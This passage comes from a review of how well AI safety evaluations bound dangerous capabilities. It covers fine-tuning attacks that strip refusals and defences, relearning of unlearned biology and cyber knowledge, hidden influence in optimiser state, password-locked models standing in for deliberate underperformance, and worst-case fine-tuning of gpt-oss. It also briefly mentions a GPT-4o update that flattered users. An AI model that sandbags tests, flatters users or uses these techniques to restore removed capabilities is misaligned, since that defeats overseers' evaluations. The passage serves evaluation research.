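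To test this, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four open models and fine-tuned each defended model on harmful answers at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. An automatic grader scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 for how useful they were to someone making a harmful request. All 72 models were more harmful after fine-tuning than at release, by an average of 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for an undefended model.

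Any increase counts as "more harmful than at release", though, and the smallest was only 0.022. The clearest exception was a robust-basin defence called VAA. With VAA, the Zephyr model's harmfulness never exceeded 0.069, but it scored only 0.425 on general tasks before the attack, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr. On Qwen3-8B with the same defence, harmfulness rose to 0.241 while general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, so the resulting model was of little use to the attacker. Each setting was run only once, and none of the six defences came from the information-removal template.

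These results concern a model's compliance more than its knowledge, and so does TamperBench's finding that five models with built-in defences also became harmful. The distinction matters because many of these defences don't try to remove what the model learned in pretraining. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that simple methods could get harmful answers from models with these defences without any fine-tuning.

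### Unlearning in the minor components

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent claim of progress on finished models. They recorded a model's activations on the forget set and split them into components, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. A few dominant components account for most of the variation and capture what the texts have in common, while the many minor components hold more of what is specific to each text.

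Standard unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change along component k that T steps of relearning reverse is approximately

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ_k² × T)

where σ_k² is the variance along the component and c is a constant. Suppose that cσ_k² is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one. After 50 steps, relearning has reversed 99% of the change in the dominant component but only 5% of the change in the minor one. This fits the earlier finding by Palit and colleagues that a shift shared by many facts can hide them all at once and is easy to reverse.

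Xiao and colleagues therefore subtract the dominant components before computing the unlearning loss, which directs the changes towards the minor ones. They tested the result as Deeb and Roger did, by retraining on 80% of the forgotten questions and measuring accuracy on the rest. The table shows accuracy after unlearning and after relearning. "MLP breaking" pushes the outputs of a network's MLP layers away from their original values. CIR, an earlier technique, removes dominant directions from each weight update.

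| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B) | 57.6% | 64.0% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% |
| RMU with minor components | 28.8% → 53.9% | 28.0% → 48.7% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and minor components | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% |

The new method, shown in the last row, kept biology accuracy close to chance and lowered general knowledge scores by less than a percentage point. Gemma and Qwen models also regained less with it than with CIR alone. Removing the same number of randomly chosen components instead let cybersecurity accuracy rise to 37.6% after relearning, so the choice of components matters.

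On these two tests, though, the minor-component method did little by itself. RMU models recovered almost as much with it as without it, and CIR alone provided much of the resistance seen in the best combination. In cybersecurity, the score rose 5.7 points during relearning instead of 17.0, but half of that difference came from a higher starting score.

Xiao and colleagues did not test whether the knowledge would return with prompts designed to get around the unlearning or with lower numerical precision. They also did not compare their results with a model that had never learned the material. Under their formula, a large enough T will reverse changes in minor components too, although they argue that the relearning signal along those components would largely average out. The result is good evidence that the knowledge is harder to recover, but not yet that it has been removed.

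### Whether a higher cost is worth having

Defenders of these methods reply that a safeguard can be useful without being permanent. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also warns that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

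The better argument for making a capability harder to restore concerns the data an attacker would need. An attacker who has to teach a model the subject from the beginning needs a good collection of text on it, whereas a few documents, or even unrelated text, may be enough to restore a capability that was merely suppressed. Creating the WMDP questions and training documents cost over $200,000, and those are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. The real material would probably be harder to assemble, because it requires expertise that most attackers lack. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how the effort of building a dataset relates to how well fine-tuning on it works.

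This protection is weak for viral proteins, whose sequences are mostly public, and stronger for subjects where the key information is scarce. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data from a viral family to predict that family's proteins well, so restricting access to the most dangerous sequences could still help.

The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt, but the developer of a closed model could benefit from this by connecting the model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted researchers only. Developers cannot restrict access this way once they release a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that current safeguards typically fail against the full range of changes that users can make, and advises developers to assess both the model they release and the many altered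 versions that may follow.

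## What a test of one checkpoint can establish

Developers usually test a model before release and then rely on the results for months, while they and other people continue to change the weights. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is therefore reassuring only if it also limits what later versions can do. The research on suppressed capabilities gives reasons to doubt this:

1. A test measures one checkpoint, with one level of elicitation.
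2. A capability that does not appear in the test may be suppressed, so that a little training would restore it.
3. The weights may change after the test.
4. Therefore, a low score is not an upper limit on what later versions of the model can do.

The conclusion does not imply that every low-scoring model hides something. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, really did lack the hazardous knowledge.

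Let s(θ, e) be the score of a model with weights θ under elicitation method e. An evaluator measures s(θ₀, e₀), but the risk depends on the best score that anyone could reach within a budget B:

s_max(B) = the highest s(θ, e) over every method e and all weights θ reachable from θ₀ within B

The tested weights and the evaluator's own method are among the options, so s_max(B) can't be lower than the measured score. The test sets a lower limit. To get an upper limit, the developer also has to estimate how much other people could add. Roughly, the model stays below a danger threshold if

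threshold − measured score > gain from better elicitation + gain from changing the weights

The safety margin is the threshold minus the model's score. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 50% on the biology questions of WMDP. The Llama model that Ataee and Triantafillou unlearned with RMU scored 32.9%, so it would pass with a margin of 17 points. After brief fine-tuning on 50 documents, it scored 69.4%.

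### How the weights change after a test

The developer is often the first to change a tested model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* recounts that OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. This was a problem of propensity, not capability, but it shows that an update with a serious fault can get through a developer's checks. An update can also undo earlier safety training without using harmful data, since cheating returned in He and colleagues' models after training on ordinary reasoning examples.

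Developers who sell fine-tuning can inspect the customer's data and the resulting model. But the customer chooses the data, and a popular service may produce far more models than anyone can test in depth. Several research teams have used such services to elicit harmful behaviour from closed models.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, users can change the model however they like and switch off any filter that came with it, and the developer can't take it back. When *Open Technical Problems* appeared in March 2026, people were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no reliable way to stop the use of existing copies. Open models also tend to pass between many people, often in different countries, which makes it hard to establish who introduced a dangerous change.

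Someone who steals a model's weights can modify them as freely as someone who downloads openly released weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, accounts for this. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends security strong enough that even well-funded groups would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone.

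### Retesting and monitoring closed models

Developers of closed models can reply that a test before release is only one of their defences. They can test again, watch how people use the model and withdraw it if something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including all internal uses that involve tools. Monitoring can catch a dangerous capability in use, whether it is new, restored or missed by the original test.

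This is a good reply as long as the weights stay secure, but it is hard to decide when to test again. A suppressed capability can return without a rise in general ability, so waiting for such a rise is not a reliable rule. The RMU model's general-knowledge score barely moved while the model regained its hazardous biology knowledge. A developer who looked only at general benchmarks would have seen no reason to repeat the biology test. Monitoring might still catch the change, but it covers only the copies that the developer runs.

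### Harmless fine-tuning

Most people fine-tune a model for ordinary tasks, such as writing better product descriptions or answering questions about tax law. In TamperBench, this kind of training weakened refusals much less than deliberate tampering did.

A harmless purpose does not guarantee a harmless result, though, as in the unlearned models that regained biology from school mathematics. Rare accidents also become likely when there are enough attempts. If each fine-tuning job has an independent probability p of restoring a dangerous capability, the probability that at least one of n jobs does so is

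1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in 10,000, a figure invented for illustration, and there are 10,000 jobs, this probability is about 63%. Most of those customers would never notice what their model could now do, so the actual risk would be much smaller than 63%. The objection is therefore strong for a hosted service but weak for an open model, where an attacker does not pick training data at random.

### Whether an attacker has a cheaper option

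A suppressed capability adds to the danger only if restoring it is cheaper than getting the same help elsewhere. Leaving aside methods that do not involve AI, an attacker's cost is the lowest of three:

cost = min(restore the capability in this model, teach it to a model that lacks it, use another model that already has it)

This objection is largely right. It implies that evaluators should care more about how much work it takes to obtain a capability than about whether the weights once contained it. Suppression therefore matters most where good training data are scarce, because restoring a capability saves an attacker the most work there.

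The disadvantage of using another model depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. *Open Technical Problems* gives a lag of 6 to 12 months, based on estimates from 2024 and 2025. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). These estimates use different tests, so they don't show exactly how fast the gap has narrowed.

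A capability hidden in a closed model may matter for only a few months before everyone can get it from an open model. Those months can still help defenders repair software or prepare for a new kind of attack. Benchmarks compare only the abilities that models display, so if an open model has suppressed capabilities of its own, the real gap between open and closed models could be smaller than the gap in benchmark scores.

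Company policies allow for this kind of reasoning. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats the added risk from a release as probably low if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its safeguards after another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

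### Capabilities that are really gone

Some capabilities that fade in training do disappear, and a low score then reflects a real limit. For example, Luo and colleagues' bilingual model could still regain French easily at step 100 of fine-tuning, but not from step 1,000 on.

An evaluator who saw only the model's output could not have distinguished these two stages. The objection shows that a low score can be accurate, but an evaluator needs other evidence to show that a particular score is accurate. Even then, the result applies only to that checkpoint. If the developer has kept the weights from step 100, someone could still steal or release a copy of the model that can easily recover French.

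### An influence stored outside the weights

The argument so far assumes that the weights contain everything that matters for further training. Training programs also keep a memory of recent updates, called the optimiser state. Adam, the algorithm in Luo and colleagues' experiments, stores two running averages for each weight: the first moment m, which averages recent gradients, and the second moment v, which averages their squares. In simplified form, each step computes

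new m = β × old m + (1 − β) × current gradient

change in weight = −η × new m ÷ √v

where η is the learning rate and β sets how slowly old gradients fade. A model does not use m or v to answer a prompt. Two training runs with the same weights but different values of m therefore give identical answers, and then move apart at the next update.

Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, showed that optimizer state can carry a hidden influence. The experiments build on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs never mention it. Xu gave one copy of a small Qwen model a bias towards owls and had it generate numbers. One student model trained on these numbers, and a second trained on numbers from an unbiased copy. Both students then continued training without the generated numbers.

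At the changeover, Xu copied different parts of the first student's training state into the second. Copying only the first moment did not immediately change the second student's weights, activations or outputs, but over the following updates its weights and activations increasingly diverged from those of an untouched copy. Neither the first moment alone nor the weights alone reproduced the full effect of the owl data. Copying both reproduced the later changes in the weights and activations almost exactly, and also reproduced the final effect on behaviour.

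The same stored difference could make owl answers less likely, about as likely or more likely, depending on the further training. Xu trained the model further in three specially designed ways, starting from the same stored difference, and measured the change in the probability of the owl answers relative to the alternatives. On a logarithmic scale, the average effects were −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658.

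Ordinary further training also produced effects in both directions. Across 42 continuations with randomly chosen data schedules, the owl data raised the final preference in 29 and lowered it in 13. Xu's formula predicted the direction correctly every time when it used all eight coming updates, but versions that used only the next one, two or four were less accurate. A similar pattern appeared in a Llama model with about a billion weights. The original data had almost no effect on the model's behaviour at the changeover, but effects in opposite directions appeared after eight further updates and grew when Xu extended the training to sixteen.

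Better elicitation would not solve this problem for checkpoint testing. Even a perfect examination of the weights would miss an influence that exists only in m, and an evaluator who could read m would still need to know the future training data. In the formula for s_max, the set of reachable weights depends on the whole training state as well as on θ₀.

The practical danger looks smaller. The largest model had 1.1 billion weights, and the traits were preferences for things such as owls, cats and the colour red. Nobody has shown that an optimiser can store a dangerous capability in this way. The memory also fades quickly. With β at 0.9, a common setting, less than 1% of the old average is left after 44 steps. By then its effects are in the weights, where a new test might detect them. People who download a model normally get the weights without the optimiser state, so the problem mainly affects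 developers who resume their own training. They can test again soon after resuming, or clear the optimiser's memory before they resume. Xu cites earlier work in which clearing it made this kind of memory effect collapse.

### Testing several checkpoints

A developer can also test checkpoints throughout training. Testing only the last checkpoint in Singh and colleagues' experiments would have given no sign that the network had once been good at in-context learning. A series of tests would have shown the ability rise and fall. In a large model, evaluators could use such a record to decide which missing capabilities to try hardest to restore. Tests just before and after refusal training or unlearning would be especially useful, because a sharp drop in performance on one dangerous subject, with no change on others, is a reason to suspect suppression.

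The tests have to be close enough together. If a capability is visible for a limited period and the tests start at a random point, then

chance of catching it = visible period ÷ interval between tests

up to a maximum of 1. A skill that appears for 2,000 steps has a 20% chance of showing up in tests 10,000 steps apart.

More tests do not help if they all miss the same thing. A masked solution may not affect the answers to ordinary questions at any checkpoint, and a poor prompt will fail every time. Repeated tests of the bilingual model's French would also have missed the rise in the effort needed to recover it. Trying to restore the capability at each checkpoint would reveal that change, but it would take much more work. Testing a series of checkpoints cannot show what a customer or thief will later do with the last one.

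Some developers already test models at more than one stage. Google DeepMind assesses various checkpoints before and after deployment. OpenAI evaluates its models during research, before employees use them for practical work, and again before outside release, with a safety review between stages.

### What companies promise to retest

The main company policies all allow for the possibility that a model will change after its first assessment, but they differ in what triggers a reassessment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own rules, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

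| Policy | When the company reassesses | Allowance for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Reports on the risks of all its public models every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one | No numerical buffer |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Checks for increased capability after post-training runs, and repeats the full assessment if the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk | Alert thresholds that should give warning before a model reaches a critical level |
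| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Tests new frontier models, updates with unexpectedly large gains, and existing models if a major change, such as offering fine-tuning or releasing weights, makes the old report inapplicable | Treats any single result as a lower limit |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Updates its report if, for example, further post-training materially changes a model's capabilities | Has treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule this out |

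Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

Most of these triggers depend on someone noticing that a model has become more capable. Google DeepMind's check after post-training uses the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores. The company may add quick versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities, which would be much more likely to catch a suppressed skill that had returned. Anthropic publishes its reports on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone has noticed a change, but it may analyse similar models together.

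The EU code also leaves room for judgement, at least as OpenAI describes its compliance. Every six months, the company decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. The first exemption assumes that the company would know if capabilities had changed, but finding out may require the tests that the exemption lets it skip.

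A footnote in the Preparedness Framework is harder to reconcile with the evidence. Under it, if OpenAI has found that a model does not reach its "High" level of danger, versions that it fine-tunes, distils or compresses from that model ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This is sensible if the first assessment found everything the model could do, which OpenAI tries to ensure by testing versions that almost never refuse. But removing refusals does not necessarily reveal knowledge suppressed by unlearning, and Zhang and colleagues found that compression alone can bring that knowledge back.

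### Safety margins

The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and a dangerous one, a requirement the company dropped in October 2024. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer and could not predict one with confidence using its methods. It had also left basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, out of some tests. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

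Suppressed capabilities can return after a small amount of fine-tuning. The 2024 policy required a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training scale that also counts better methods, or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Fine-tuning on fifty documents is far below a fourfold increase, so a margin measured in scale, though it protects against the next, larger model, gives almost no protection against a small change to the present one.

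OpenAI's approach does not require an exact number. In August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. Before making a final decision about the level, it tightened security and paused any work on the model that did not meet the new requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This is a sensible response to a high but inconclusive score. A suppressed capability, however, may produce a score close to chance, and evaluators could then confidently rule out the danger and be wrong.

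The policies are also inconsistent in how they handle changes that other people make to a model. OpenAI adapts its tests to the access it expects attackers to have, and gives fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights it plans to release. A closed model might therefore never be tested this way, although anyone who stole its weights could fine-tune it. Google DeepMind secures its weights against theft and unauthorised modification, but its framework allows an open release if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

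## Fine-tuning as a way to measure hidden capability

An evaluator can reduce uncertainty about later versions of a model by making some of the likely changes to its weights before testing it. The evaluator fine-tunes a copy of the model, either to stop it refusing or to make it better at a dangerous task, and then tests the copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls this a necessary step before a developer releases a model's weights.

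The fine-tuned copy's score is only a lower limit on what someone else could get the model to achieve. It is hard to know how close the score comes to the maximum for a real model, so researchers have tested the method on models in which they hid a capability themselves.

### Models locked with a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. In one case, they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model that was good at programming. The training examples paired prompts containing the password with good programs, and other prompts with answers from a much weaker one-billion-parameter model. An evaluator who didn't know the password would therefore think the model was bad at programming.

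The researchers could use the password to find the model's true level, which evaluators normally lack. This makes it possible to calculate how much of the hidden capability a method recovers:

share recovered = (score after fine-tuning − locked score) ÷ (score with password − locked score)

For example, if a locked model scores 10% at first, 50% with the password and 42% after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning has recovered 80% of the hidden capability.

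Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models without the password. On tasks with long answers (writing code, solving maths problems and explaining bugs), a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. On a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single-letter answer carries less information than a program and is easier to memorise.

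Poor demonstrations limited recovery, even when there were many of them. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed Llama 7B but often did far worse than they did with the password. This is a problem for testing the most capable models, because there may be no better model or willing expert to provide demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this problem weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

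Training on one part of a subject usually unlocked the rest. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored performance on the others, and in a model locked on both mathematics and programming, demonstrations of one helped to unlock the other. Skills locked with different passwords also tended to return together, although those locks were weaker from the start. Transfer between subjects was less consistent in the multiple-choice test. Although school mathematics had restored biology in the RMU models, demonstrations from a subject outside the locked set did little in this test, so an evaluator who trains a model only on harmless tasks could miss a hidden capability.

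Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to score answers, but it can reinforce only what the model already produces. In one version, the researchers repeatedly had a locked model answer a batch of problems, then trained it on the best tenth of its answers. If a tenth of the answers are correct, the model trains only on correct ones, but if one in a thousand is correct, only about 1% of the first round's training examples are correct, and the model may never start to improve.

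Reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance on programming and explaining bugs when the locked model started from a reasonable level. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that seldom found a right answer, and it failed on models locked to produce random tokens. Brief training on mediocre demonstrations often helped reinforcement learning reach a high score sooner.

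Hidden skills were harder to recover when a model had been trained with the lock from the start. In a toy task that required applying simple functions in sequence, unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked by later fine-tuning, though the amount was still small.

Other hidden capabilities may be harder to recover, because a password is a simple switch and the researchers had strengthened these skills before locking them. They also did not try to protect the locked models against clever prompts, so their experiments are a poor test of prompting. The models are now several generations old.

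Hofstätter and colleagues tested prompting more directly in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They used ordinary password locks and a harder lock based on circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on chosen text. Prompting recovered the hidden answers to multiple-choice questions from both kinds of model, but adjusting the activations while the model ran did not. In a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden skill from models with the harder lock. They recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access to do it.

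Similar methods may help with models that deliberately underperform on tests, although a model trained to imitate a weaker one is only a rough stand-in for them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used fine-tuning in this way before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

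The researchers trained one version to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its general abilities. For the two dangerous fields, they used reinforcement learning on relevant tasks and let the model use tools, including a web browser.

The effect of refusals was clearest on a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The original model scored about zero because it always refused, while human experts scored about 20%. After fine-tuning, the model scored higher than the experts.

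In other tests, the model still fell short of strong human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. In cybersecurity, the original model had not refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Fine-tuning raised its score on professional-level hacking puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and it could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Many of its failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches.

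Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways to raise the cybersecurity scores, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would be risky for an attacker trying to avoid detection on a live system.

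The fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o3 on only one of four internal biology tests, by one point, and did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level of danger in both fields. On biology tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model was about as good as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model, with browsing.

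According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what was possible. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

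Wallace and colleagues did not give the competing open models the same training as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what those models could do at worst. This errs on the side of caution by making gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They acknowledge that comparing new models with existing ones has a more serious weakness, since a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each model is only slightly more capable than the last.

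OpenAI later applied the same result to two models that it had fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that the extra training included no biology or cybersecurity data. The amount of extra training matters too. If it cost c, an attacker who starts from the new model with a budget of B can reach nothing that was out of reach from the old model with a budget of B + c:

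s_max(new model, B) ≤ s_max(old model, B + c)

The old result is therefore a reasonable guide to the new models if c is small compared with B and the first test came close to the maximum.

### Versions of 2026 models without refusals

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar but narrower test of the company's open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company trained versions of them to comply with harmful requests, then tested these versions on tasks involving hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They remained comparable to existing open models and offered no new help with these tasks. This is good evidence that refusals were not hiding an unusually dangerous capability. But an attacker could also train the models to get better at the dangerous tasks, which this test did not cover.

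OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the closed model GPT-6.2 Astra to test before its release in November 2026. The versions shared a checkpoint but had different safeguards, and one unreleased version had no biological safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed results compared with earlier models, with no clear jump in biological capability.

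Testing several versions also exposed a fault in the safeguards. With the external filters turned off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then provided an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only those would have missed the problem.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic based its assessment of overall risk on Mythos, the more permissive version. Testing Mythos is more informative than testing Fable, though Mythos's safeguards may still hide some of what the model can do.

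Some versions with fewer refusals are released as products. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol for approved security professionals. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that the Cyber version completed 95% of a set of higher-risk requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 with its safeguards on. It was also better than Sol at turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI evaluated the new version separately and again rated it "High" but below "Critical".

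Because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to refuse less and to develop attacks better, these results do not show how much of its extra skill Sol already had. Comparing the original model with a version trained only to comply, as the Safety Gap Toolkit does, would separate the two effects more clearly.

### Revealing too little and teaching something new

Fine-tuning can miss a capability because the demonstrations are poor, the model never finds a good answer to reinforce, or the training covers the wrong material. Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated gpt-oss because their training sets were small and left out some important skills. The sets had many cryptography puzzles, for instance, but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They add that more elaborate tools might have helped the model.

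The model might also have lacked knowledge, because OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and roughly halved several other sets of biology text. Wallace and colleagues thought that further pretraining on the filtered documents might add more capability than reinforcement learning had. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way, and found little difference on biology tests. An attacker might therefore gain little by adding more ordinary biology text, but the comparison does not show what restoring the most hazardous documents would do.

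Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so it is an error to treat all the improvement as evidence of capability that was hidden in the original model. The total improvement can still help an evaluator judge how dangerous a released model could become, because an attacker can also teach the model new things.

To estimate the hidden part, an evaluator can give an ignorant baseline the same training and subtract its improvement:

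hidden part ≈ improvement of tested model − improvement of ignorant baseline

Suppose fine-tuning raises the tested model's score from 30% to 62% and the baseline's from 28% to 40%. The gains are 32 and 12 points, so about 20 points of the tested model's gain probably came from hidden capability. This is only an estimate, since one model may learn faster than the other for unrelated reasons.

Most of the biology improvement in gpt-oss came from removing refusals and from giving the model a web browser. Both can help an attacker, but a browser can supply facts that aren't in the model's weights, so only the improvement from removing refusals is evidence of a suppressed capability.

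A score can also exaggerate the danger. OpenAI reran its protocol test after finding that an earlier version overestimated performance. Fine-tuning may damage a model's other abilities. Zloczower and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model complies with harmful requests and remains generally capable.

Even an accurate score on a biology test measures only part of the risk. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step towards an attack, which would also require materials, laboratory work and a way to release the agent. Testing the whole process is very hard, so evaluators test its parts separately.

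### What a useful report states

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the gpt-oss experiments, and its review gives a good idea of what outsiders need to know. Its 17 recommendations included stating the attacker's assumed computing power, expertise and access to data, and separating failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. METR also asked how the scores changed when the model used more computation during the test.

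OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the recommendations, while METR counted eight. METR considered five of its six most urgent requests fulfilled. The sixth was for clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not disclose them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much higher the scores would have had to be to change the decision.

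METR carried out the review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI considered only recommendations it could implement within 14 working days. The review did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for its own work and publish the result, which someone else could misuse.

The urgent recommendations did not include an ignorant baseline. The table compares the main details a report should give with what Wallace and colleagues provided.

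| Detail | Why it matters | In the gpt-oss study |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | An attacker with more resources may get further | Assumes a computing budget of at least a million dollars |
| Training data | Other data may reveal or teach more | Describes the main sources, including 264 hacking puzzles |
| Starting checkpoint | Other checkpoints may respond differently | Uses a near-final checkpoint with capabilities similar to the final model's |
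| Ignorant baseline | Separates hidden capability from new learning | Has none; o4-mini had seen more biology, not less |
| Progress during training | Rising scores suggest that longer training would achieve more | Plots some biology scores over the course of training |

The choice of checkpoint can affect measured capability even when nobody fine-tunes the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that METR tested an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. A reader who assumed the two were identical would overestimate the released model's ability at AI research.

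The score at the end of training can also understate what a model can do. If a model scores 40%, 48% and 54% after three equal periods of training, the last score is not its maximum. Even a flat curve does not prove that the model has reached its limit. Some of the password-locked models improved little with reinforcement learning because they almost never produced a correct answer to learn from.

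Evaluators can test their procedure by locking a harmless skill in a copy of the same model and checking whether the procedure recovers it. Deeb and Roger tested theirs in a similar way, using birthdays they had deliberately hidden.
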